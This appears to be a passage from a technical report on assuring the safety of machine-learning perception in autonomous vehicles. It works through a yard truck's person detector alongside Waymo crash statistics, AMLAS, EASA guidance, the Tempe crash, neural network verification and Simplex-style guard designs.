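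With a measure like this, a truck in the yard could slow down when confidence drops, which a 30-year average would not allow. But the model learned its probabilities from a commercial flight simulator, in clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. A truck could report 99.9% confidence and be wrong for a reason that never came up in the simulation. Checking a claim of one miss in ten million against the model would also require the long record that the company lacks. Both methods are therefore better at using limited evidence and finding weak spots than at confirming extremely low rates.

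### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the results, which Waymo released in September.

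Waymo compares its crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. Crash rates differ from street to street, so Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

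| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, at 48%.

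The percentages imply that Waymo had about three serious crashes over this distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95% range for the reduction still runs from roughly 85% to 99%. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

Waymo has already corrected the any-injury figure for crashes that people don't report to the police. Carscoops suggests that these unreported crashes mean Waymo's cars are even safer than the figures indicate, but that could be true only of serious crashes. Empty cars could bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone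 is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The second comparison addresses another objection, that the human group includes old cars without modern safety equipment.

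The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. The researchers had to judge which crashes counted, and they relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

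### What the miles can say about deaths

Waymo doesn't list deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than average. With one death, it would need about 435 million.

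Supporting a claim that the death rate is one tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 13 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in 2026. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect more than a tenfold improvement. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who called it nowhere near good enough, and they put the widely accepted target at 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Waymo, in contrast, points to RAND modelling in which deploying cars slightly better than human drivers prevents more deaths than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The choice of policy determines whether the existing evidence is nearly sufficient or falls short by a factor of 100 or more.

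Waymo offers indirect evidence of safety. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused these crashes, so simulating them can't reveal new dangers that the software itself might create, such as a robotaxi that stops and then moves again, dragging a pedestrian.

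### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for each one. The pooled data are a fair basis for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but not whether a particular release is safe. To judge a release, Waymo relies on a separate assessment beforehand.

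A bad release would show up sooner in the figures for minor crashes than in those for serious ones. If a release made the cars no better than human drivers, it would cause about 15 injury crashes in a week of 4 million miles instead of the usual three, and someone would notice. But it would add less than one serious crash on average, with a 43% chance of none. Minor crashes can therefore serve as an early warning, as long as whatever makes serious crashes more likely also causes more minor ones.

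Fixing a fault also changes the system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make it. They see no way to become confident in a fix from testing alone except by running the new version for a long time without trouble.

Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. Waymo calculated in 2026 that a typical driver covering its miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, while its own cars had none. But a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten by June 2026, so Waymo's record of none is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes there.

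Applying the Los Angeles record to Atlanta requires an argument that the differences between the cities don't affect how the software performs. For some conditions, such as heavy snow, there is no record to apply, because none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. Even for cities with plenty of data, the result depends on the comparison method. IIHS found that Waymo's advantage was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, whereas Waymo's own injury figures show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different human benchmarks.

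The yard company has far less data to divide among versions. If it updates the detector every three months, each version gets about 250,000 crossings. Even with no misses, those crossings support a miss rate of only one in 83,000, which is 120 times the budget. The company could stop updating the detector and let the crossings accumulate, but its trucks would then run for 30 years with every weakness the detector had on the first day, including any that the engineers had since learned to fix.

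## Evidence about the machine-learning component

The yard company can't wait 30 years for 30 million clean crossings, so it needs other evidence that its person detector works. It can examine how the manufacturer specified, trained and tested the detector, and what can be proved mathematically about the result. One method for organising this work is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version with a worked example about detecting stop signs.

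AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the component's development. If the team finds a problem in a later stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | Question | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the component do for the whole system to be safe? | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | What must the model achieve, in measurable terms? | ML safety requirements and a check that they are the right ones |
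| 3. Data | Do the data cover what the requirements demand? | Separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Did the team choose and train a suitable model? | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on data its developers never used? | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still meet them inside the real system? | Integration test results and a log of assumptions |

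The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses many of the same issues under the name "learning assurance". According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on sample data will perform well enough on new data in operation. Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

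AMLAS produces an argument, whereas EASA lists objectives for the developer to meet. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use to meet these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for suitable ones in a two-year project, and their findings were published in EASA's *MLEAP* in May 2024. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. EASA's draft (2026) adds operations with no human user present, which is closer to the yard.

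### Turning "see people in time" into requirements

At the scoping stage, the requirement contains no ML metric and would be the same if a radar did the detector's job. For the yard, it is the limit of one missed person in ten million. The usual weakness is an incomplete description of the environment, such as one that omits kneeling mechanics. Such gaps tend to lead to incidents that match no listed hazard. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applying AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer found a new hazard only during deployment: the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

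The second stage translates the requirement into terms that a developer can test. For the yard, the developer can start with distance. At 20 km/h, with the same response time and braking as in the loading-dock example, a truck needs 7.9 metres to stop. Suppose the company wants the detector to start finding people at 12 metres. The truck covers the 4.1 metres between those two distances in about 0.74 seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector seven chances to find a person.

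If the truck brakes as soon as the detector finds a person in any image, it hits someone only when all seven images fail. Suppose the detector misses a person in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent. The probability of seven misses is then

0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷

A detector that finds people in only 90% of images would exactly meet the budget if its misses were independent, but they are not. If a mechanic's posture causes the first miss, it will probably cause the other six. Even a detector with an excellent average can miss one person in 10,000 in every image taken of them. The company therefore has to limit runs of consecutive misses as well as the share of images missed.

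Reducing false alarms can make the truck more likely to miss a person. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues allow the detector to report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images. At ten images a second, a 1% rate would give a yard truck 360 false alarms an hour. The company could make the truck wait for two detections in a row, which would cut this to about four an hour if the errors were independent. However, the truck would then not stop if the detector alternated between finding and missing the person. With the same 90% detector, the chance of missing someone rises from one in ten million to about one in 660. To bring that chance back within the allowed limit, the detector would have to find people in about 99.5% of images, even if misses were independent.

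The company might end up with these requirements:

- **Distance:** The detector must find anyone in or entering the truck's path before the truck is too close to stop, starting at 12 metres. If a person first comes into view closer than that, it must find them in the first two images, and a speed limit has to do the rest.
- **Posture:** The requirement applies separately to people who are standing, crouching, kneeling or lying down, including when a trailer hides half of the body.
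- **Lighting:** It applies separately in daylight, at dusk, under floodlights and with low sun shining into the lens.
- **Consecutive misses:** Two of the seven images must produce detections in a row, so six misses in a row always count as a failure.

Published results support separating the conditions. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes tests of pedestrian detectors in which hiding a person's ankles, knees or hips made the largest difference to the miss rate, 21.1 percentage points on average. Hiding parts of the head made a difference of 4.7 points. A trailer's drawbar is likely to hide the legs of a mechanic behind it.

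A person's size in the image matters less in the yard than on a motorway. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a set of driving images, cites a US rule that a car at 100 km/h must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. At that distance, a child one metre tall is only 16.5 pixels tall on one of the sensors considered. A kneeling mechanic of the same height, 12 metres from a yard truck with that sensor, would be about 69 pixels tall.

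Each condition also needs a definition that a computer can apply to thousands of images. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) identifies night scenes by their average brightness and share of dark pixels, and motion blur by a measure of sharpness.

A common weakness at this stage is choosing a familiar metric without showing that a better score makes people safer. Paterson and colleagues translate their stop-sign requirements into a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a single score that combines misses, false alarms and the position of the box drawn around each sign. They add that developers must show that this threshold satisfies the original safety requirements. Without that step, a pedestrian detector's score can improve because it finds more upright people far away, even while it gets worse at finding people kneeling nearby. Breaking the score down by distance and posture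 reveals the problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which evaluates 44 networks, accordingly gives priority to people close to the vehicle.

A precise requirement can still be insufficient on its own. One example in the 2021 guidance requires every box the detector produces to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This helps the vehicle locate pedestrians. But a detector that produces no boxes also meets the requirement, so the company would need a separate limit on missed pedestrians.

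### The Tempe crash: a pedestrian where there was no crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report shows that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

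The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause violent stops, and it relied on the human operator to act in the meantime. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash. When a crash was unavoidable, the system was designed only to give a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving.

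The operator had looked towards a mobile phone for about a third of the trip and braked only after the impact. The Board named this inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

More training images of pedestrians might have helped the classifier, but they would not have changed the one-second delay or the deletion of earlier positions, which were design decisions in conventional software. A test set in which everyone used a crossing would not have exposed those decisions. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, whenever a requirement depends on human oversight. But their illustrative pedestrian requirement covers only people "on or close to the crossing", so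 a team that copied it would leave out someone in Herzberg's position. To avoid these problems, the yard company can require a truck to brake for any object moving into its path, whatever its label, and to keep the object's earlier positions when the label changes.

### Data: complete compared with what?

Because training data largely take the place of a written specification, AMLAS sets four criteria for them. Relevant data resemble what the component will encounter, such as images from the trucks' own type of camera. Accurate data have correct labels. Balanced data include enough examples of each class, even rare ones. Complete data cover all conditions named in the requirements.

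The number of combinations needed for completeness grows quickly. The stop-sign example varies rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden, with three or four settings for each, giving up to 1,728 combinations. If the yard company used a similar list and added four postures, it would have 6,912. Many of them, such as a person lying down in heavy rain with low sun, might not occur in a year of recording.

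Teams often fill such gaps with synthetic images, as Paterson and colleagues do for heavy rain. But artificial rain may be easier for a detector to handle than real rain. This problem shows up as a high score on the synthetic images and a low score on the few real ones, so the company should report the two scores separately.

Aviation researchers found no good way to measure how complete a dataset is. The EASA project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even some of them. All the methods needed experts to interpret the results. Completeness is hard to measure because nobody can calculate what share of possible situations a dataset covers without knowing all of those situations.

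The project also describes a conflict between representing real conditions and covering rare cases. If 1% of crossings involve kneeling people, a representative set of 100,000 images contains only 1,000 such images. The company may want 20,000 for training, but the set then no longer shows how often people kneel. The company must therefore record the real proportions and use them when it calculates an overall miss rate.

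### Choosing a model without fooling oneself

In the learning stage, developers train many candidate models and record in a log why they chose each design. They then pick one by comparing the candidates on the internal test data, but a model can score best by chance. Suppose a team trains 100 detectors that all miss 1% of kneeling people, and tests each on 1,000 images. The average detector misses ten. If the errors are independent, at least one of the 100 will probably miss three or fewer by chance, and the team will choose it and report a miss rate of 0.3% or less. On new images, it will still miss about 1%. For this reason, under AMLAS the developers don't see the verification data until they have chosen a model.

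Mathematicians have tried to guarantee in advance how far performance can fall on new data. Such a guarantee is called a generalisation bound. In a simple version, a team picks a model from N possible ones using n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, the model's true error rate is at most

error on the examples + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

The second term grows with the number of models the team could have produced. A network with 13,000 parameters (the numbers it learns in training), each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 416,000 possible settings. With a million examples, the bound allows the error rate to be about 38 percentage points higher on new data. For a network with 3.6 million parameters, the figure is over 600 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

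Researchers have much sharper bounds than this one, but the EASA project found the same pattern. The bounds it tried were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the examples, which would not be true if a yard hired a night shift.

### Testing on new images

The fifth stage begins with held-out tests, which use images that played no part in development. They provide direct evidence of how the detector performs on similar images. Leakage between the datasets often weakens this evidence. If a team splits the frames of a video at random, one frame of a loader can land in the training data and the next, taken a tenth of a second later, in the test data. The detector then scores highly on a scene it has practically been trained on. Leakage shows up as a sharp drop in performance in a new yard. The company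 can prevent leakage by splitting the data by day, place and person.

Paterson and colleagues recommend filling the verification set with difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The resulting pass rate helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, where hard cases are much rarer.

Testers can also increase a disturbance gradually to find out when the component stops meeting its requirement. In an illustrative result for stop signs, the detector meets its requirement until artificial fog reaches 0.5 on the scale used. This supports a claim about that kind of fog up to that level. Before using such a result, the yard company would have to find out how many metres of visibility 0.5 corresponds to and whether real fog affects the camera in the same way.

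An adversarial test looks for the worst small change to an image instead of a typical one. A program calculates which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to push the detector towards a mistake. A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses that other attacks could find.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can settle what an attack leaves open. The most common property is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

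the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε

In one standard benchmark, each image consists of 3,072 colour values, and ε allows every value to change by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Counting only whole steps, this allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants of each image. A proof can cover all of these variants, which are too many to test individually.

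Verification tools typically calculate ranges instead of single values. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process through the final layer. If the correct answer scores highest across the whole final range, the property holds. The ranges often become too wide to show whether it holds, because the tool ignores some of the connections between values. The tool can then split the problem into smaller ranges and check each one, but the number of pieces can grow enormously.

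Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks used in the 2025 edition, which give a rough idea of the network sizes these tools are tested on.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
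| ViT | Classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Judging the distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The tools cannot necessarily prove every property of a network in the table. For VGGNet16, the questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The benchmark's ViT networks use the transformer design common in modern AI, but with fewer layers to make them easier to verify. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The benchmark excludes images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts could fool the network, and images that a simple proof method could settle. It uses 100 of the remaining images for each network.

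Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both years. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is worse than none. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on rounding. Verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs a network rounds its results, so the tool's result and the network's actual output can differ when an image is very close to the boundary between two classes.

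A proof of local robustness does not show that the answer is right. If the yard's detector misses a kneeling mechanic, a tool might prove that it also misses the mechanic in every slightly altered version of the image. A proof about small changes in brightness also does not cover the same mechanic leaning to one side, which alters thousands of pixels by large amounts. The cGAN benchmark attaches a second network that generates road images from five numbers, one of which is the distance to a vehicle, so the tool can check a whole range of distances at once. This is closer to what engineers care about, but the result applies to generated images and not to photographs.

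The EASA project also concluded that most of the robustness properties current methods can verify are local, except in systems with few inputs. It recommended combining formal proofs with statistical tests, which can sample a much wider range of inputs but can't rule out failures between the samples.

### On the truck

The sixth stage checks whether the evidence still holds when the model runs in the real system. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then compress it for a smaller one by storing its parameters less precisely. The model may score a person at 0.51 before compression and 0.49 afterwards, which is below a braking threshold of 0.5. The typical weakness is relying on results from the original model. This weakness is revealed when the same images produce different answers on the truck, so Paterson and colleagues advise repeating the verification tests on the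 deployment hardware. EASA likewise distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model" that runs in the aircraft.

In operation, a detector can also output a measure of its uncertainty, such as a score for each box it draws. Engineers call the scores calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a person. Calibrated scores help the truck decide when to slow down. But calibration is an average across boxes, so the scores could be too low for people standing up and too high for people kneeling, and still match overall. If the detector draws no box around someone, there may be no score for that person.

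Conformal prediction, one of the methods the EASA project suggests, uses labelled examples to set a margin of error for a model's predictions. Engineers measure how far off the model was on each example and set a margin wide enough to cover nearly all of the errors. The error on a new example from the same source is then guaranteed to fall within the margin with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network works. However, a finite margin that fails at most once in ten million cases requires at least 9,999,999 examples, and the guarantee is an average over easy and hard cases.

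Predictions can also agree and be wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests that compared the average and spread of predictions about a stop sign with the distance a car needed to stop, which was 19 metres at 25 mph. In some cases the predictions at first agreed that there was no sign, and a check for disagreement would have missed this failure.

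Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain that monitoring the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) is not enough, because a model learns only an approximation of the ODD. Snow is outside the yard's ODD. A mechanic lying under a trailer is inside it, but there may have been too few training images for the model to learn from. In other cases, there were enough images, but training still left a gap in what the model learned.

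An out-of-distribution detector has a good chance of flagging the snow and some chance of flagging the mechanic. The last kind of gap is hardest to catch because the image may look ordinary. The technique therefore supports the claim that a truck will notice some situations for which the company has little evidence, but not the claim that the person detector is right whenever no alarm goes off. The out-of-distribution detector also needs its own tests, and testers can only try the unfamiliar situations they think of.

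### When the component is a general-purpose model

The yard's detector has one task, whereas a foundation model is a much larger model that a supplier trains on broad data for many uses. Examples include language models and vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly build foundation models into vehicles, drones and robots. The yard company, for example, could replace its detector with a bought-in vision-language model and the instruction "Report any person in the truck's path". Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional ML components, not large language models.

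Scoping becomes harder because the model has no bounded task. The same model can describe the weather or translate a road sign, and a small change in the instruction may change its answers about people. The company would have to treat the exact wording of the instruction as part of the component and retest after every edit.

The company can see little of the data stage. If the supplier doesn't disclose its training data, the company can't check whether the data include people kneeling beside trailers, or whether the model has already been trained on a public set of pedestrian images. The company's own unpublished recordings are better test material, as long as it doesn't give them to a supplier that trains on customers' data. The development log called for in AMLAS would also belong to the supplier.

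Foundation models often have billions of parameters, far more than the largest network in the competition table. Zheng and colleagues see severe problems of scale and specification in applying formal methods directly to such models. They also stress that a model's high benchmark scores don't establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

Evidence from deployment can suddenly stop applying if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because an update may change the model's behaviour even when the trucks and the instruction stay the same. Either a contract that fixes the version or a model that the company can download and run itself would help. Otherwise, the company would have to repeat its tests after each update, assuming that the supplier announces its updates.

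Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models should assist such systems without controlling them directly. The model would turn camera images into a structured list of objects and their positions. It would also output its uncertainty, how long the information is valid and the conditions in which it is reliable, and it could return "unknown". Engineers could then verify the conventional software that uses the list. The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested product, and even a perfectly verified planner would still drive ahead if the model omitted a mechanic from the list. The researchers accept that better perception alone can't remove this kind of uncertainty.

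A foundation model could be more useful to the company for checking old recordings than for use on the trucks. Because its training was broad, it may recognise postures that are missing from the yard's own data. Engineers could use it to search the recordings for people the detector missed, and check each result by eye. A false alarm would then take only a few seconds to dismiss. However, the model could miss some of the same people as the detector, so finding no one would be only weak evidence that the detector had missed no one.

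### The uncertainty that remains

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, hold that such evidence reduces uncertainty but does not remove it. They trace the uncertainty to the environment, the sensors that observe it and the system that interprets the observations. They also use a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow, which helps show what more evidence can achieve.

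The first level of uncertainty is chance, such as electrical noise that varies from one image to the next. The second is how precisely the evidence lets someone estimate a probability. If the company tests 30,000 crossings instead of 3,000, it can state the miss rate more precisely. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid. Another 27,000 crossings recorded in June wouldn't help with December evenings, but a smaller number recorded in December would. At the fourth level, people don't understand the situation well enough to give a reliable probability at all. For example, nobody can calculate how often the detector will encounter a type of scene that no one has imagined.

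Burton and Herd acknowledge a debate about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for a function as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. Burton and others had earlier made such an argument for a simple function, using a type of model whose properties they could determine with high certainty. For more complex functions, Burton and Herd recommend combining measurements with reasoned arguments and continuing to reduce the remaining uncertainty after deployment.

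One objection is that this exposes the people in the yard to whatever the company has not yet learned. Human drivers and conventional software also fail in ways that nobody foresaw, but that supports deployment only if the company has reason to think that the unknown part is small. The unknown part is fourth-level uncertainty, which the company can't measure, though it can look for signs of it. Suppose a truck stops just short of a mechanic lying on a wheeled board, a posture that nobody had listed separately. The company can add the posture to its requirements, collect images, retrain the detector and test it again. If near misses keep revealing new postures month after month, the list is still far from complete. If new postures stop appearing, the company has some reason to think that the list covers the common ones, but it still doesn't know how many rare ones are missing.

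## Designs that limit how much depends on the machine-learning component

The yard company can't show by testing alone that its detector misses only one person in ten million, and the detector will always have weaknesses that nobody has thought of. But the company can redesign the truck so a miss seldom leads to a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two views of how much engineers should rely on such a design and how much on the ML component.

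### Two views of where confidence should come from

On the dependability view, engineers trust the ML component as little as possible. They surround it with simpler parts, such as guards, that they can assure by conventional means, and argue that the system is safe even when the ML component is wrong. Confidence in critical systems has traditionally come from a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which nobody has for a large neural network. But engineers can specify, review and test a small guard until they have good reason to think it contains no faults. They can also retrain the ML component without revising the safety argument, because the argument assumes nothing about that component.

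On the trustworthiness view, engineers claim assurance for the ML component itself, based on how they developed, analysed, tested and restricted it. AMLAS supports such claims. The best argument for this view is that simple guards can do little. Automatic emergency braking mainly addresses forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite American data on 5.9 million accidents in 37 categories, and tests in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A component that interprets the whole scene can detect trouble earlier, so the vehicle can slow down gently or change lanes.

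Bloomfield and Rushby work mainly from the dependability side, but they see a spectrum between the two views because engineers can give an ML component partial credit. The yard shows how this works. Suppose the company fits each truck with a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam ahead of the truck and triggers the brakes if anything within stopping distance reflects it. The truck then hits someone only if both devices fail:

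chance of a hit per crossing = detector's miss rate × scanner's failure rate when the detector has missed someone

The result must be no more than one in ten million, and the company can divide that budget in several ways.

| Detector may miss | Crossings without a miss to support this | Scanner may fail, once the detector has missed someone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | 1 time in 10 million |
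| 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1 person in 10 million | 30 million | Every time |

The company takes a pure dependability view if it allows for the detector missing everyone, and a pure trustworthiness view if it allows for the scanner failing every time. A scanner that fails once in 10,000 demands can't meet the target alone, but it raises the detector's allowable miss rate to one in 1,000. Testing the detector to that rate takes 3,000 crossings. The yard has that many in little more than a day, although the company would need to spread them over different seasons, postures and lighting. If it wants 95% confidence in both devices together, it can aim for 97.5% in each, which raises the number of crossings needed to about 3,700.

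### How a guarded design works

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. In an ML system, it works like this:

1. The ML function proposes an action, such as driving on at 20 km/h.
2. A conventionally assured check works out whether the action would take the system outside a safe region.
3. If it would, a switching rule hands control to a fallback.
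4. The fallback, such as braking, keeps the system inside the safe region.

The safe region contains the states from which the fallback still works. A truck at 20 km/h needs 7.9 metres to stop, so it is inside the region when a person is ten metres ahead and outside it when the person is five metres ahead. The system must switch to the fallback before the truck leaves the region. If it switches much earlier than necessary, the truck keeps stopping for people it could have passed safely.

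Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no ML, either to perceive the surroundings or to act. One example is a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect that the drone is leaving the block, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however badly the ML performs.

Road vehicles are harder to guard because the check needs information about other people and vehicles. Typically, an ML perception system builds a model of the surroundings, and a planner uses it to choose actions. If the perception system misses a loader, the model shows an empty lane, so a guard that checks actions against the same model gives no protection. The guard needs its own way to detect the loader.

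A variant called Perception Simplex uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. A conventional algorithm groups the measured points into obstacles without identifying them. From the geometry of the beams, engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres for a yard truck. The algorithm is then guaranteed to detect a mechanic lying down, 25 centimetres high, from 7.5 metres away. That is slightly too late at 20 km/h, but a truck at 19 km/h can stop in time. The proof therefore gives the company a speed limit, which is easy to enforce.

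### Letting the guard use ML output

Perception Simplex can respond to danger only by stopping the vehicle, and it may stop for obstacles outside the vehicle's lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to avoid needless stops by passing information both ways between the guard and the ML system. The guard can send the ML planner an obstacle's location so that the planner can propose a new action, which the guard checks before accepting. The guard also uses the ML system's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, release the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignore those further away.

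Engineers normally keep unverified ML output out of a guard. Bansal and colleagues prove that a guard can use an ML function without losing its protection against missed obstacles, as long as no information flows between that function and the obstacle detector. Lane detection meets this condition, but a program that cleans up images for the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault in it could disable both the detector and the guard.

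They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the ML system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's own lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
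| ML system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With either guard, a completed route took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. Neither guarded design completed a route with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, because the run ended once the vehicle stopped. The ML system in these tests could not accept information from the guard, so Bansal and colleagues tested passing that information in another simulator. There, the vehicle changed lanes in time and completed 29 of 39 runs.

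The safety proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It therefore does not cover a loader who steps out from behind a trailer. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

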